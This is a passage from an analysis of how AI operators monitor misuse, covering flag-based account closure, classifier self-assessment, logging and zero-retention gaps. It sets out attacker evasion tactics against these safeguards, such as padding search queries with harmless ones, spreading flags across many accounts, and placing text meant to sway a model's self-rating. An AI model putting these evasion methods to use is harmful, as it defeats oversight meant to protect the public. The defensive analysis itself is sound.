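An operator can make a search more expensive by closing accounts that collect too many flags. If a search produces $F$ flags and the operator closes each account after $L$ of them, the attacker needs

$$\frac{F}{L}$$

accounts. Suppose that a search takes 600,000 queries and the classifier flags half of them. With 300,000 flags and a limit of 30, the attacker needs 10,000 accounts. If each account costs $5 to set up, that comes to $50,000, or about 150 times what AISI spent on queries against Anthropic's classifiers.

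A lower limit makes the search more expensive still, but it also closes more innocent accounts. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, and the count starts again each month. An ordinary user sends 1,000 requests a month, and a heavy user, such as a developer running agents, sends 20,000. If false flags occur independently, the limits have these effects:

| Flags before closure | Accounts the attacker needs | Ordinary users closed each month | Heavy users closed each month |
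|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 | 8% | Almost all |
| 10 | 30,000 | About 1 in 9 million | 99.5% |
| 30 | 10,000 | Almost none | 2.2% |
| 100 | 3,000 | Almost none | Almost none |

A limit of 10 would be fine for ordinary users but would close nearly every heavy user's account. A limit of 30 would still close one in 45 heavy accounts every month, which few companies would accept. The operator could raise the limit to 100, but then the attacker would need only 3,000 accounts.

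Reducing false positives helps more than changing the limit. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one request in 10,000, a limit of 10 would close about one heavy account in 21,500 each month. The operator could then use that limit instead of 30, and the attacker would need three times as many accounts.

Another option is to track the share of each account's requests that the classifier flags. The heavy user in this example takes about 30,000 requests to collect 30 flags, and the attacker takes 60 requests. A rule that closes an account after 10 flags in any 100 requests would catch the attacker almost immediately and would hardly ever affect someone whose false flags are scattered at random.

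The attacker can get around this rule by mixing every 18 search queries with 82 harmless ones, which keeps the rate at nine flags per 100 requests. The search then takes 3.3 million queries instead of 600,000, but at a twentieth of a cent each, they cost only about $1,700. Attackers can also choose a search method that triggers fewer flags but needs more queries that pass, as researchers did with image classifiers.

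Honest users' flags also tend to cluster. A student revising for a toxicology exam might set off the classifier ten times in an afternoon and then not again for months. A strict automatic rule would close the student's account, so an operator should have a way to check what the flags were about.

The monthly reset also helps a patient attacker. With a limit of 30 flags, someone with 1,000 accounts could collect 29 on each every month without losing any accounts, and would finish the search in a little over ten months. If flags never expired, this wouldn't work, but an ordinary user with one false flag a month would lose their account after two and a half years. The operator may have time to retrain the classifier during those ten months, which would make some of what the attacker had learned out of date.

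An attacker needs more accounts if the operator can link them to each other. Suppose that whenever the operator closes an account, it uses shared payment details or a common network address to find and close nine others that the attacker hasn't used yet. The attacker then has to set up ten accounts for every 30 flags, or 100,000 in total. Identity checks raise the price of each account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company has defences against fraudulent account creation, but doesn't say how many fake accounts get through.

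Chen and colleagues suggest hiding which query triggered an account's closure by closing accounts only at fixed checkpoints, each set at a query count about 10% higher than the last. The delay gives the attacker at most about 10% more queries from each account.

### Having the model assess its own conversations

Counting flags doesn't help once an attacker has found a jailbreak that the classifier misses, because the account then looks innocent however harmful the answers are. To catch this misuse, the operator needs a check that doesn't depend on the front-end classifier.

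Anthropic introduced one in October 2026. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after responding. The system appends a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude replies with a brief assessment. The assessment covers whether there was a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, with a one-sentence explanation.

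This takes little extra compute because the system still has Claude's intermediate calculations for the conversation in memory, so Claude only has to process the new instruction and write a few words. A separate model of the same size would have to process the whole conversation first. The assessments should also improve as the models do, since the model that had the conversation also judges it.

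On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues used the stronger classifier as the standard, so these figures don't account for misuse that both missed.

A false positive rate of 1% also produces many false flags. Suppose the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million. Self-assessment would catch 780 of them and flag about 10,000 others, so only about one flag in 14 would be correct by the stronger classifier's standard. At two minutes per conversation, reviewing them all would take about 360 hours. The priority score matters because reviewers can start with the highest-scoring conversations. If 50 of the 1,000 conversations were high-priority, self-assessment would flag 47 of them.

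Since June, self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers. This is probably the best evidence that self-assessment adds something, because Zhang and colleagues' comparison with the stronger classifier can't show these benefits. Some of the "false positives" may therefore be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier didn't recognise.

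A cover story that fooled Claude once may fool it again. The attacker's text is still in Claude's context when it writes its assessment, so the text could also contain something meant to influence the rating.

But a jailbreak that gets Claude to answer may still produce an answer that looks suspicious when the only question is whether someone should check it. An attacker who doesn't see the assessment also can't easily tell which changes would make it more favorable.

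### Keeping records and acting on them

Some misuse is visible only across an account's conversations. For example, one flattering comment about a politician is harmless, but thousands from the same account may be an influence operation. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then checks the summaries together for problems. Anthropic also looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity.

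Anthropic uses automated systems and human reviewers, and can warn a user or, in severe cases, close the account. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* also describes an intermediate step, where the company temporarily makes its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break the rules. It can remove the stricter filters after a period with few or no violations.

Like OpenAI's stricter treatment of high-risk accounts, this can move a boundary that an attacker has already mapped. An honest user who set off the filters by accident gets more refusals for a while but keeps the account.

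All of this monitoring depends on records. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for its contractors for 11 months. Constantin reports that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer, and the monitoring that should have backed up the filters failed along with them.

Anthropic could search the original transcripts later because it had kept them. Claude Sonnet 5 checked everything the people in those conversations had written and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search could have missed something, because staff didn't review transcripts that Sonnet 5 rated safe.

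Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and surveillance of dissidents. The cases show how much investigators can learn about an operation. In one, they identified more than 20 organisations that a suspected Russian espionage group had targeted. Anthropic says it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

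Apart from one case of distillation, none of the operations in the report used Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic credits those models' safeguards for the absence of cyberattacks using them, and that may be right. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only about two months of the period, and misuse that Anthropic failed to detect wouldn't be in the report. The company also chose the most notable cases, so we can't use them to estimate what share of misuse it catches.

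### What arrives too late, and what stays out of sight

Monitoring usually happens after the model has answered, so its value depends on how long the attacker needs. Anthropic assumes that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of questions, which leaves time to notice a pattern and close the account. Cyberattacks can be much faster. In one case from the September report, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who saw the conversation the next morning could have limited the damage but not prevented the break-in.

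Attackers can also use somebody else's account. The same report describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key has a history of legitimate use, and its normal traffic may be so heavy that a few hundred suspicious requests hardly change the totals. Closing the account would also harm the victim. The operator therefore has to notice when the account's pattern of use changes, for example when someone starts using a retailer's key to scan other companies' networks.

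Monitoring is difficult if the operator doesn't keep the traffic. Banks, hospitals and other customers with confidential data often insist on zero data retention, under which the AI company doesn't store their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) acknowledges that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. With more than 100 customers, the company developed a system that keeps the data needed for monitoring in cloud storage the customer controls. It promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready, and so accepted weaker monitoring of some of its most capable models for several months.

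The system entered public beta in November 2026. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it is meant to help these customers spot misuse spread across many requests. The customers investigate the alerts themselves, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

Sending alerts to the customer should work well for a bank whose API key has been stolen, since the bank wants to stop the thief and knows what its normal traffic looks like. It works less well if the person misusing Claude is also the one who handles the alerts, or if the whole company is a front. A small firm may have nobody with the time or training to investigate alerts.

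Compact fingerprints could be another compromise, because an operator could compare queries without storing readable conversations. But fingerprints of text can sometimes be reversed by guessing. Researchers recovered most of the hidden features in Chrome's phishing filter by hashing words until they found matches. Blacklight's secret number would prevent outsiders from doing this, but the operator knows the number, so customers would still have to trust the AI company.

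An operator with complete records can still miss a harmful project. Someone can split the work into requests that each look harmless and spread them over several accounts or several companies' models, and each operator may then see too few of them to recognize the pattern.
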